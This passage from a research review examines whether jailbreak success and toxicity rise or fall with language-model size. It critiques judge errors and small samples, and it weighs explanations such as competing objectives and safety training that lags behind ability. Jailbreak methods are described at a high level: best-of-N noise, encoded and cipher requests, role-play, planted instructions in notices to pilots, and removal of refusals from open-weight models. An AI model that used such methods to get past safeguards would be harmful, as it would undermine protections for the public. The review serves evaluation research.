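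With a perfect judge, the study's design would still limit what it can show about size. The largest model is less than five times the size of the smallest, and no two models differ only in size. Even the three Llama models come from three different versions.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as survival in a medical trial estimates survival in a wider population of patients. Three-year survival on one drug can't be fairly compared with two-year survival on another, however many patients took part. An ASR likewise has a definite meaning only when a study specifies what counts as success, what population of requests it covers and what the attacker may do. If any of these differs between a small model and a large one, the two rates estimate different things.

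The judge must also measure that probability equally well for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two systems that each comply half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on both gives them average success rates of 46% and 60%. Those figures imply the following counts for every 100 replies:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that really comply | 50 | 50 |
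| Complying replies that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Safe replies that the judge wrongly flags | 8 | 15 |
| Total flagged (ASR) | 46% | 60% |
| Judge's errors | 20 | 20 |

If system B were a small model and system A a large one, ASR would appear to fall 14 points with size even though nothing had changed. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both models. Correcting an ASR for judge error, as in Pal's audit, therefore requires the judge's error rates for each model separately.

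Judges sometimes make more errors on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of refusing for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Badly chosen requests can create a trend even when the judge makes no mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Some larger models refuse fewer harmless requests than smaller models in the same family, as the Gemma 3 and GPT-oss results in *SSP-Bench* showed. If a test set counted harmless prompts as harmful, those larger models would look less safe when they were only being more helpful.

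### Checking judges against people

To find out how far judges' errors vary, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared them with human ratings. The team used 100 *HarmBench* requests and five attack methods, including plain requests, on four models from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. An automated judge screened the replies, and people rated 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They found only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper attaches that percentage to the harmless replies, which does not fit its own counts.)

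The team then tried four other judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy depended on which model wrote the reply. On plain requests, for example, the *HarmBench* classifier was right for 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of replies from the 27B Gemma model. Replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall.

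These figures understate how accurate the judges are across a whole audit, because people rated only replies that a judge had already flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals, which judges recognise easily. But an ASR counts flagged replies, so errors among them affect it directly.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On several requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. Even on the 41 requests that they scored most accurately, their average accuracy was only 70%.

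Biroli's human audit shows that two judges can make very different errors. The study used best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many randomly altered versions of a request until one works. Biroli altered the requests mostly by adding noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as unsafe, while the *HarmBench* classifier flagged 0.3% of the same replies.

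Biroli then labelled 500 replies from the 3B model by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and weighted the results to represent all four million replies in that run. Only 14% of the replies that Granite flagged were harmful (95% interval 9% to 23%), compared with 79% of those that *HarmBench* flagged (70% to 86%).

*HarmBench* raised fewer false alarms than Granite but missed more harmful replies. Of the harmful replies that at least one judge had flagged, Granite caught 85% and *HarmBench* 30%. Together, the judges may have missed far more harmful replies than they caught. Biroli found three harmful replies among 96 that neither judge had flagged, and the run had 3.8 million unflagged replies. Even at the low end of the margin of error, about 40,000 of these would be harmful, compared with roughly 29,000 of the flagged ones.

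The choice of judge also reversed the comparison between the 3B and 7B models. Biroli describes a model's resistance to each prompt as a barrier:

**E = −ln(q)**

where q is the share of attempts on that prompt that succeed. A higher barrier means a safer model. The table gives the average barrier over 400 prompts and converts it back into a typical success rate per attempt.

| Judge | Barrier, 3B | Barrier, 7B | Typical success rate, 3B | Typical success rate, 7B |
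|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 3.07 | 4.40 | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| *HarmBench* | 6.53 | 6.07 | 0.15% | 0.23% |
| Both must agree | 7.56 | 6.74 | 0.05% | 0.12% |

The 7B model was nearly four times as hard to break per attempt as the 3B model when Granite judged the replies, but easier to break when *HarmBench* judged them or when a success required both judges to agree. Every judge scored the same replies, so the reversal comes entirely from the scoring. The differences between the models are larger than sampling error would explain, but they do not establish which model is safer, because Biroli used weaker noise on the 7B model and labelled replies only from the 3B model.

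The more attempts each prompt gets, the more likely a judge is to record at least one false success. On the 20 prompts that the 3B model resisted best, Biroli estimates that Granite wrongly counted about 1.4% of replies as successes. At that rate, 200 attempts would produce at least one false success 94% of the time. After 10,000 attempts per prompt, Granite had recorded at least one success on all 400 prompts. When both judges had to agree, 39 prompts had none.

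*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem when it ranked attacks. The team multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. In one comparison, this moved best-of-N, which makes many attempts, from the most successful attack to the least. A size study that allows many attempts could similarly overstate small models' compliance if the judge raises more false alarms on their replies.

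### Failure-First's "model size paradox"

Failure-First, a project that tests AI systems with hostile prompts, claims in *Model Vulnerability Findings* that larger models are easier to jailbreak, which it calls a "model size paradox". It reports success rates of about 10% for 34 models below 7B parameters, 10% to 39% for 12 models between 7B and 13B, and 59% to 74% for five models of 70B or more. It proposes the familiar explanation that larger models are better at following complicated instructions, including hostile ones.

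The top group has only five models, so one or two developers with weak safety training could account for much of the jump. The summary gives neither the number of attempts per model nor the scoring method. The project also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it recommends separate testing for models of different sizes and Failure-First sells red-team assessments, safety audits and monitoring.

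Failure-First's *Capability Does Not Imply Safety* originally reported an attack success rate of 85.7% for Llama-3.3-70B on attacks that exploit a model's reasoning. That figure came from six successes in seven attempts, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 97%. In February 2026, the project announced that its keyword classifier had flagged helpful, step-by-step explanations of mathematics as harmful content. Most safe replies had answered a complicated decoy question and ignored the harmful request attached to it.

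Failure-First then tested eight models from 1.2B to 120B parameters, with 20 to 25 attempts per model, and used a classifier to check responses for usable harmful content. Success rates ranged from 4% to 17%, with no significant relationship to model size.

The small sample was not the main cause of the error. The new rates lie far below the interval of 49% to 97%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only seven attempts. More attempts scored by the same classifier would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error. The retest is also too small to rule out a moderate size effect. One success in 25 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 20%, and four in 24 with anything from 7% to 36%. Failure-First stopped describing the result as "inverse scaling" and left the question open until it has more than 50 attempts per model for each era of attack.

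*Model Vulnerability Findings* does not mention the correction, and a broader analysis by the same project contradicts its size trend. Failure-First's *The Capability-Safety Transition Zone* sorted 3,419 results from 44 models into eight size ranges. ASR was 36.3% for models below 2B parameters, 18.0% from 2B to 3B, 35.3% from 7B to 12B, 20.8% from 70B to 200B and 41.7% above 200B. The report gives a rank correlation of −0.286 between size and ASR, but the eight rates it lists give +0.286. With only eight points, neither value would be good evidence of a trend.

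In some of these size ranges, most of the results come from a single model. DeepSeek-R1 supplied 148 of the 156 results above 200B, and one Llama 3.2 model supplied 241 of the 250 between 2B and 3B. The analysis also mixed verdicts from a language model and the keyword classifier, which agreed with each other little better than chance (kappa = 0.126).

Failure-First now argues that the developer matters far more than size. Among 21 models in its *Safety Training Return on Investment*, the developer accounts for 65.3% of the variation in ASR and parameter count for 1.1%. But those models came from 12 developers, and sorting 21 models into 12 groups at random would account for about 55% of the variation on average. *HarmBench* is much better evidence that developers matter. More usefully, Failure-First estimates that detecting a real change of two or three points for each doubling of size would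 take about 60 models or more.

The project has continued to make and correct errors of this kind. Failure-First's *Frontier Model Safety* calls Mistral Large 3 "meaningfully worse" than DeepSeek V3.2 because its ASR was 50.0%, compared with 41.2% for DeepSeek. Those rates come from five successes in 10 attempts and seven in 17, so their 95% intervals, 24% to 76% and 22% to 64%, largely overlap. *New Models, Same Vulnerabilities* withdraws the project's earlier finding that certain defences raised attack success by about 10 points. The effect had appeared in about 40 replies scored by keywords but disappeared when the project graded more replies with a better method.

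### Checks for a size comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that auditors confirm that the requests are really harmful and report the judge's errors for each system. For a comparison between model sizes, that advice and the cases above suggest these checks:

- The models should come from one family and version, run on the same service with the same settings, and get the same number of attempts. Failure-First recorded no successes against three models on a hosted service, but 20% to 75% when it ran the same models directly.
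- The study should report harmful, partly harmful, incoherent and refusing replies separately at every size. Readers can then see whether the trend survives a change of scoring rule.
- People who do not know which model wrote a reply should label a random sample from each size, including replies that the judge did not flag. About 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies per model would estimate each error rate to within roughly 10 points.
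- The number of requests should match the size of the difference in question. Reliably telling an ASR of 40% from one of 50% takes about 390 requests per model.
- A correlation across models should treat each model as one observation, however many replies it wrote. The seven-model evaluation had 1,750 replies but only seven observations about size.

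## Competing explanations, set against the cases

No single explanation fits all the results. Differences in the amount and coverage of safety training explain most of the differences in compliance. Small models' trouble with complicated attacks explains many of the cases where compliance rises with size. The idea that larger models track context more closely fits the toxicity results for base models, but it predicts the wrong trend in the cases where attack success rate (ASR) falls most steeply with size.

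### What has to be explained

The two parts of the size claim rarely both hold in the same set of models. They both hold, but only weakly, in *DecodingTrust* and in one of the three series tested by Kini and colleagues. Yi and colleagues found the clearest case in Qwen2.5, where larger models complied less with plain requests and more under attack.

The jailbreak results conflict. ASR fell steeply with size in Pal's audit, stayed roughly level in most families in *HarmBench*, and rose in Gemma 3. Qwen2.5 is the hardest case to explain, because its ASR fell between 0.5B and 7B in Pal's audit but rose over the same range in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Differences between the models alone cannot account for both results, so an explanation must also involve the attack or the scoring.

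### Following all instructions more closely

Larger models may follow both hostile and protective instructions more accurately. *DecodingTrust* suggested this as a reason for GPT-4's behaviour. If it is right, the gap between a model's behaviour under hostile and protective instructions should widen with size.

All three series tested by Kini and colleagues match this prediction. In Qwen2.5-Instruct, for example, the difference in toxicity between adversarial and non-toxic system prompts grew from 17 points at 1.5B to 40 at 14B. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) also supports the prediction, finding that safety reminders inserted while a model reasons improved safety more in larger models. But the larger models were also safer without the reminders, which better instruction-following alone would not predict.

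Protective instructions can work well even in small models. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), a 32-word safety instruction cut the attack success rate on Gemma 3 4B from 26.5% to 2.4%. A larger model could hardly improve on that, so this kind of test could miss a difference in how well small and large models follow instructions.

Other results count against the explanation. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested whether models that assess notices to pilots would obey instructions an attacker had planted. Attack success rates ranged from 52.9% to 63.9% across seven open models from 8B to 120B, with no trend by size. The 8B and 70B models had the highest rates, and the 120B model had the second lowest. The test had no matched control, and it could not detect a rise that was complete by 8B, roughly where the rise ended in two of Kini's three series.

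The sharpest conflict is between *DecodingTrust* and *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which both tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *DecodingTrust* found GPT-4 more obedient. *Jailbroken* gave both models a hostile system prompt followed by 32 harmful requests, and GPT-3.5 complied with 88% of them and GPT-4 with 53%. However, *DecodingTrust* instructed the models to use rude language, whereas *Jailbroken* requested things that OpenAI had specifically trained its models to refuse. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

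As that contrast shows, the explanation that larger models follow instructions better does not predict whether a model will follow a hostile instruction or its safety training when the two conflict. The explanation works best where safety training is weak or where the instruction asks only for a change of tone.

### How closer tracking of context can produce both trends

A simpler version of the idea applies to base models. Suppose the toxicity of a continuation depends on the toxicity of the prompt in a straight line:

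**T = a + b × p**

Here T is the toxicity score of the continuation, p is that of the prompt, a is the toxicity a model would produce after a completely harmless prompt, and b is how closely it follows the prompt. With invented values, a large model that starts lower but follows the prompt more closely gives these scores:

| | a | b | After a mild prompt (p = 0.1) | After a toxic prompt (p = 0.9) |
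|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Large model | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The large model is less toxic after the mild prompt and much more toxic after the toxic one. The two lines cross at p = 0.25, so toxicity would fall with size in a study whose prompts were mostly below that level and rise in one whose prompts were mostly above it. Together the two models reproduce both halves of the size claim, although neither has any safety training or tendency to follow instructions.

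This explanation fits Gopher fairly well. The larger Gopher models wrote slightly less toxic text without a prompt, and the toxicity of their continuations rose more steeply with the prompt's toxicity, at least up to 7.1B parameters. The explanation also accounts for why a polite introduction changed the trend, since it made the whole context less toxic. It does not fit Askell and colleagues' finding that toxicity rose with size even after non-toxic prompts, which would require *a* to stay level or rise as models grow.

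The same equation fails for Pal's audit, where ASR on requests wrapped in a jailbreak template fell steeply with size in both the Qwen and Llama families. A jailbreak template makes the context more hostile, so a larger b should make large models comply more.

The equation leaves out refusal. An aligned model that reads its context more closely may refuse more reliably, because it is better at detecting harmful requests. Close reading could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on how the model was trained to respond to what it reads. That would also explain the opposite trends that Yang and colleagues found for harmful requests from users and harmful text in a model's own reasoning.

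### Small models that fail to understand the attack

An attack can fail because the model refuses or because it loses track of what the prompt asks. In simplified form:

**ASR = u × (1 − r)**

where u is the probability that the model understands the wrapped request and r is the probability that it refuses a request it has understood. If u rises with size while r stays the same, ASR rises although the model has become no more willing to help. The rise should be largest for complicated attacks and should stop once nearly every model understands them.

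Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand as compliance, refusal or unclear, so both terms can be estimated. They sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 32 requests in a standard text encoding that the models had to decode.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 1 | 11 |
| Refused | 2 | 21 |
| Unclear | 29 | 0 |
| ASR | 3% | 34% |
| Clear replies (u) | 9% | 100% |
| Refusals among clear replies (r) | 67% | 66% |

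GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused equally often when they replied clearly, so GPT-4's higher ASR came entirely from understanding more of the requests. GPT-3.5 gave only three clear replies, so the equal refusal rates could easily be chance, but the difference in understanding is far too large to be chance. GPT-4 had similar trouble with a less common encoding, where 62% of its replies were unclear. Wei and colleagues expected later models to understand more such formats and so become vulnerable to attacks that earlier models could not understand.

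A more recent result fits that forecast. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that worked on strong commercial models but scored 0% on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. These three replied with gibberish or vague fragments rather than refusing. They are older or smaller than the models that complied, but none has a published size, so the result concerns capability more than parameter count.

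Lack of understanding cannot explain a fall in ASR as models get larger. In Pal's audit, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the most incoherent replies but also had the highest ASR. The explanation is also weak for Gemma 3, which was tested on short requests.

### Safety training that competes with helpfulness and lags behind ability

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. Training also penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. An attacker can therefore write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or producing unlikely text.

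The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read many languages, formats and codes from its training text, but safety training uses a much smaller and more conventional set of examples. The model may then be able to follow a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

To test the idea of competing objectives, Wei and colleagues changed the instructions in two attacks so that they no longer conflicted with refusal. GPT-4's compliance dropped from 25% to zero in one attack and from 22% to 6% in the other. This supports the mechanism, but the researchers acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect, since the models were closed and they could not inspect the training.

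The two mechanisms imply different effects of model size. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, so making the model larger should not remove them. This fits Pal's finding that jailbreak templates multiplied the odds of compliance by broadly similar factors at every size. Mismatched generalisation could get worse with size, because safety training has to cover each new ability. ASR should fall for familiar attacks, which developers can train against, and rise for unfamiliar formats that only larger models understand.

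GPT-4 complied less often than GPT-3.5 with three role-play attacks that users had shared online (75% versus 97%, 50% versus 97%, and 53% versus 78%), but more often with encoded requests. Claude v1.3 refused every request under two of these role-play attacks and 91% under the third, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. Yet each of the 32 requests succeeded against Claude under at least one of the attacks in the study. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity".

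*SafeRBench* (2025) reports something similar in reasoning models. Safety improved with size in the DeepSeek and Qwen3 series, but a Qwen model with 235B parameters often treated malicious requests as if they had a legitimate purpose. The study attributes this to an overgeneralised tendency to help. The evidence comes from one model with a mixture-of-experts design, and the idea of a size threshold was proposed after the result.

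Later work supports the mechanisms but does not test the effect of model size. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) found that combining attack techniques could defeat defences that worked against each technique alone, as one would expect if safety training covers only familiar patterns. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) more cautiously treats both mechanisms as a leading hypothesis and describes the reasons for particular failures as "insufficiently understood".

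The controlled experiments by Howe and colleagues are a partial counterexample. After the same kind of adversarial training, larger classifiers kept more of their robustness when the attack changed slightly, so the training generalised better in larger models. But moving a string of tokens to a new position is a much smaller change than writing a request in a new code. Larger models may generalise better from their safety training and still acquire abilities faster than the training can cover them.

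### Differences in safety training between released models

Size may matter less than the amount and timing of each model's safety training, which differ across released models. If safety training is the main cause, attack success rates should vary widely between developers and between releases, and the trend within a family should depend on which of its models the developer trained most carefully.

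*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) put 283 plain questions about biological weapons to Meta's Llama models. Llama 3.1 complied with almost none at 8B, 39% at 70B and 3% at 405B. All three models belong to one version, so neither size nor release date can easily explain the spike at 70B. The newer Llama-3.3-70B complied with 18%, less than half its predecessor's rate but still far above the 405B model's. The most likely cause is something specific to the training of the 70B models.

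Differences between model generations can also be larger than differences between sizes. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded about 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Both the rise and the fall appeared in every run. The paper suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disturbed its safety training, but its results do not rule out a change in the training data or the alignment method. The search may also simply have more to find in a more capable model, which would be an effect of ability rather than safety training.

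In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026), the attack eventually succeeded on 99% of requests to Qwen3-1.7B, 96% to Qwen3-4B and 97% to Qwen3-8B. The paper concludes that training matters more than size within this range. Rates so close to 100% leave almost no room for a size trend, so they are weak evidence that none exists. The results for plain requests are more informative about training, because Mistral-7B complied with 60% of them and the smaller Qwen3-4B with only 3%.

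Safety training still cannot be the full explanation. In controlled experiments by Chang's and Howe's teams, larger models seemed to gain more resistance to attack from the same safety examples.

This explanation can also fit almost any result. Developers rarely publish how much safety training each size received, so any rise or fall can be attributed to an undisclosed difference in that training. The date can be checked, but it cannot explain the fall in Qwen2.5, whose sizes all belong to one version. To test whether the amount of safety training explains the results, a developer would have to apply the same published set of safety data to every size in a family.

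### Different measures and faulty judges

The last explanation is that the divergence is a measurement artifact. Toxicity classifiers and jailbreak judges measure different things, and judges make different mistakes on different models. If this explanation is right, rescoring the same replies should change the trend, and measuring both conditions with one reliable instrument should eliminate it.

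Rescoring reversed the order of the two Qwen2.5 models that Biroli tested. Scoring errors can also be mistaken for an effect of training. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, a large gap between two generations of Llama almost disappeared under a second judge, so differences between model generations are as vulnerable to judge error as differences between sizes.

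Mixing measures can also hide agreement. Deniz and colleagues found almost no correlation (about −0.02) between their new safety ranking and the average of nine older tests until they dropped the two tests for harmful language.

Differences in measurement are a good reason to doubt comparisons between studies, but they don't explain several trends within studies. *DecodingTrust* used the same classifier and the same two models under both system prompts, and GPT-4 still wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3.5 under the hostile one. Kini and colleagues also scored every condition in the same way. The fall between Qwen2.5-7B and 72B remained after Pal's harshest correction for incoherent replies.

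### Predictions and cases

| Explanation | Prediction as models grow | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models follow all instructions better | Hostile and protective instructions both have more effect | *DecodingTrust*; the three series tested by Kini and colleagues | Pal; *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*; the hostile system prompt used by Wei and colleagues |
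| Larger base models track context more closely | Less toxic text after mild prompts, more after toxic ones | Gopher, with and without a polite introduction | Non-toxic prompts in Askell and colleagues; ASR in Pal |
| Small models fail to understand attacks | ASR rises for complicated attacks, then levels off | Encoded requests in Wei and colleagues and in Phare | Pal; short requests put to Gemma 3 |
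| Safety training competes with helpfulness and misses new abilities | ASR falls for familiar attacks and rises for unfamiliar formats | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Wei and colleagues; harmful text in a model's own reasoning | Howe and colleagues, in part |
| Models received different safety training | No fixed trend; large differences between developers and releases | *HarmBench*; Llama 3.1 in Dombrowski and colleagues; three generations of Gemma | Models given the same safety examples by Chang and colleagues |
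| Measures differ or judges err | The trend changes with the scoring | Biroli; Deniz and colleagues | *DecodingTrust*; Qwen2.5-7B and 72B in Pal |

Several of these explanations can be true together, and some results need more than one. In Qwen2.5, for example, a small model may fail to follow a sophisticated attack but comply with a simple template, while a larger model can follow both but refuses the template. ASR would then rise with size in a study that used sophisticated attacks and fall in one that used simple templates. Nobody has tested this by running both kinds of attack on the same models with the same judge.

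### Recognising harm and producing it

A model that gets better at recognising harm will not necessarily produce less of it. Two studies from April 2026 looked inside models for the parts that recognise harm and the parts that produce it.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for parameters that contributed to harmful replies but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, or 40,000 to 80,000 parameters in an 8B model. Setting similar numbers of randomly chosen parameters to zero had almost no effect.

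Without these parameters, Llama 3.1 8B's harmfulness score under one attack fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model could still explain why a request was harmful almost as well as before, and it still identified every harmful request in the test, but it mislabelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. Further training on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful replies, which suggests that the knowledge had remained in the model.

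Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful replies and recognising harm depend on largely separate parameters. The separation worked better in one direction than the other. They could remove the ability to detect harm from Qwen2.5-14B while leaving most other abilities intact, but every attempt to remove it from Llama damaged the model's general use of language.

The separation was much clearer in aligned models than in most base models, and in Qwen2.5 it grew with size. At 1.5B, the team could not reduce harmful replies without losing general ability. At 7B they could, though with a marked trade-off, which was smallest at 14B and 32B. The size result covers only one model family and one attack, and it concerns how a model's abilities are arranged rather than how often it complies.

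In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) studied six models with 1B to 7B parameters. They ran each model on a harmful prompt, replaced one layer's activity with activity recorded from a matching harmless prompt, and measured how much the predicted next word changed. They conclude that early layers detect that a prompt is harmful and late layers produce the harmful reply. But the measure is ambiguous for aligned models, which usually refuse the harmful prompt and answer the harmless one. For these models, the change in the predicted word may reflect the decision to refuse more than the process that produces harmful text.

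These results help explain how recognition could improve with size while compliance rises, falls or stays level. Abusive language and dangerous help still depend on some of the same parameters. When Orgad and colleagues removed parameters they had identified using malware requests, the models also produced much less hate speech. A divergence between toxicity and compliance therefore more likely comes from what the prompts ask for and what the model has learned to refuse than from unrelated parts of the model.

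### Harm per compliant reply

ASR counts how often a model complies, but a large model's answer may be far more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. The expected harm from a request depends on both:

**expected harm = rate of compliance × harm done by each compliant reply**

Dombrowski and colleagues estimated something close to this for biological weapons. They multiplied each model's rate of compliance with dangerous questions by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, and called the result its effective dangerous capability. They then removed the models' refusals and measured it again. They call the difference the safety gap, meaning the dangerous capability that the safeguards had suppressed. The table uses their results for the removal method that best preserved the quality of the replies.

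| Model | Complied, safeguards intact | Accuracy | Effective capability, safeguards intact | Effective capability, refusals removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75% | 67% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 75% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 81% | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21% | 84% | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 57% | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
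| Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 66% | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 82% | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

With refusals removed, effective capability rises with every increase in size in both families. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. This holds overall, but in Llama the gap is slightly smaller at 70B than at 8B because the 70B model complied with more of the questions before refusals were removed.

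A fall in compliance can therefore overstate the fall in harm. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for which this removal method failed, complied with 74% of the questions and had an accuracy of 51%. From that model to the 72B one, compliance fell by 72% but effective capability fell by only 53%. The gap between these two falls is probably larger, because a model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. After a correction for guessing, accuracy rises from 35% in the smaller model to 79% in the larger one, and effective capability falls by about 36%.

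The estimate is rough because the knowledge test uses harmless questions, and knowing the answer to one is not the same as giving someone a working plan. The tool that judged compliance also takes account of how specific a reply is, so some of the difference in ability may be counted twice. Even so, the figures show why a low ASR in a large model is only partly reassuring. If someone finds a jailbreak that works, or removes the refusals from an open-weight model, the larger model can give them more useful help.
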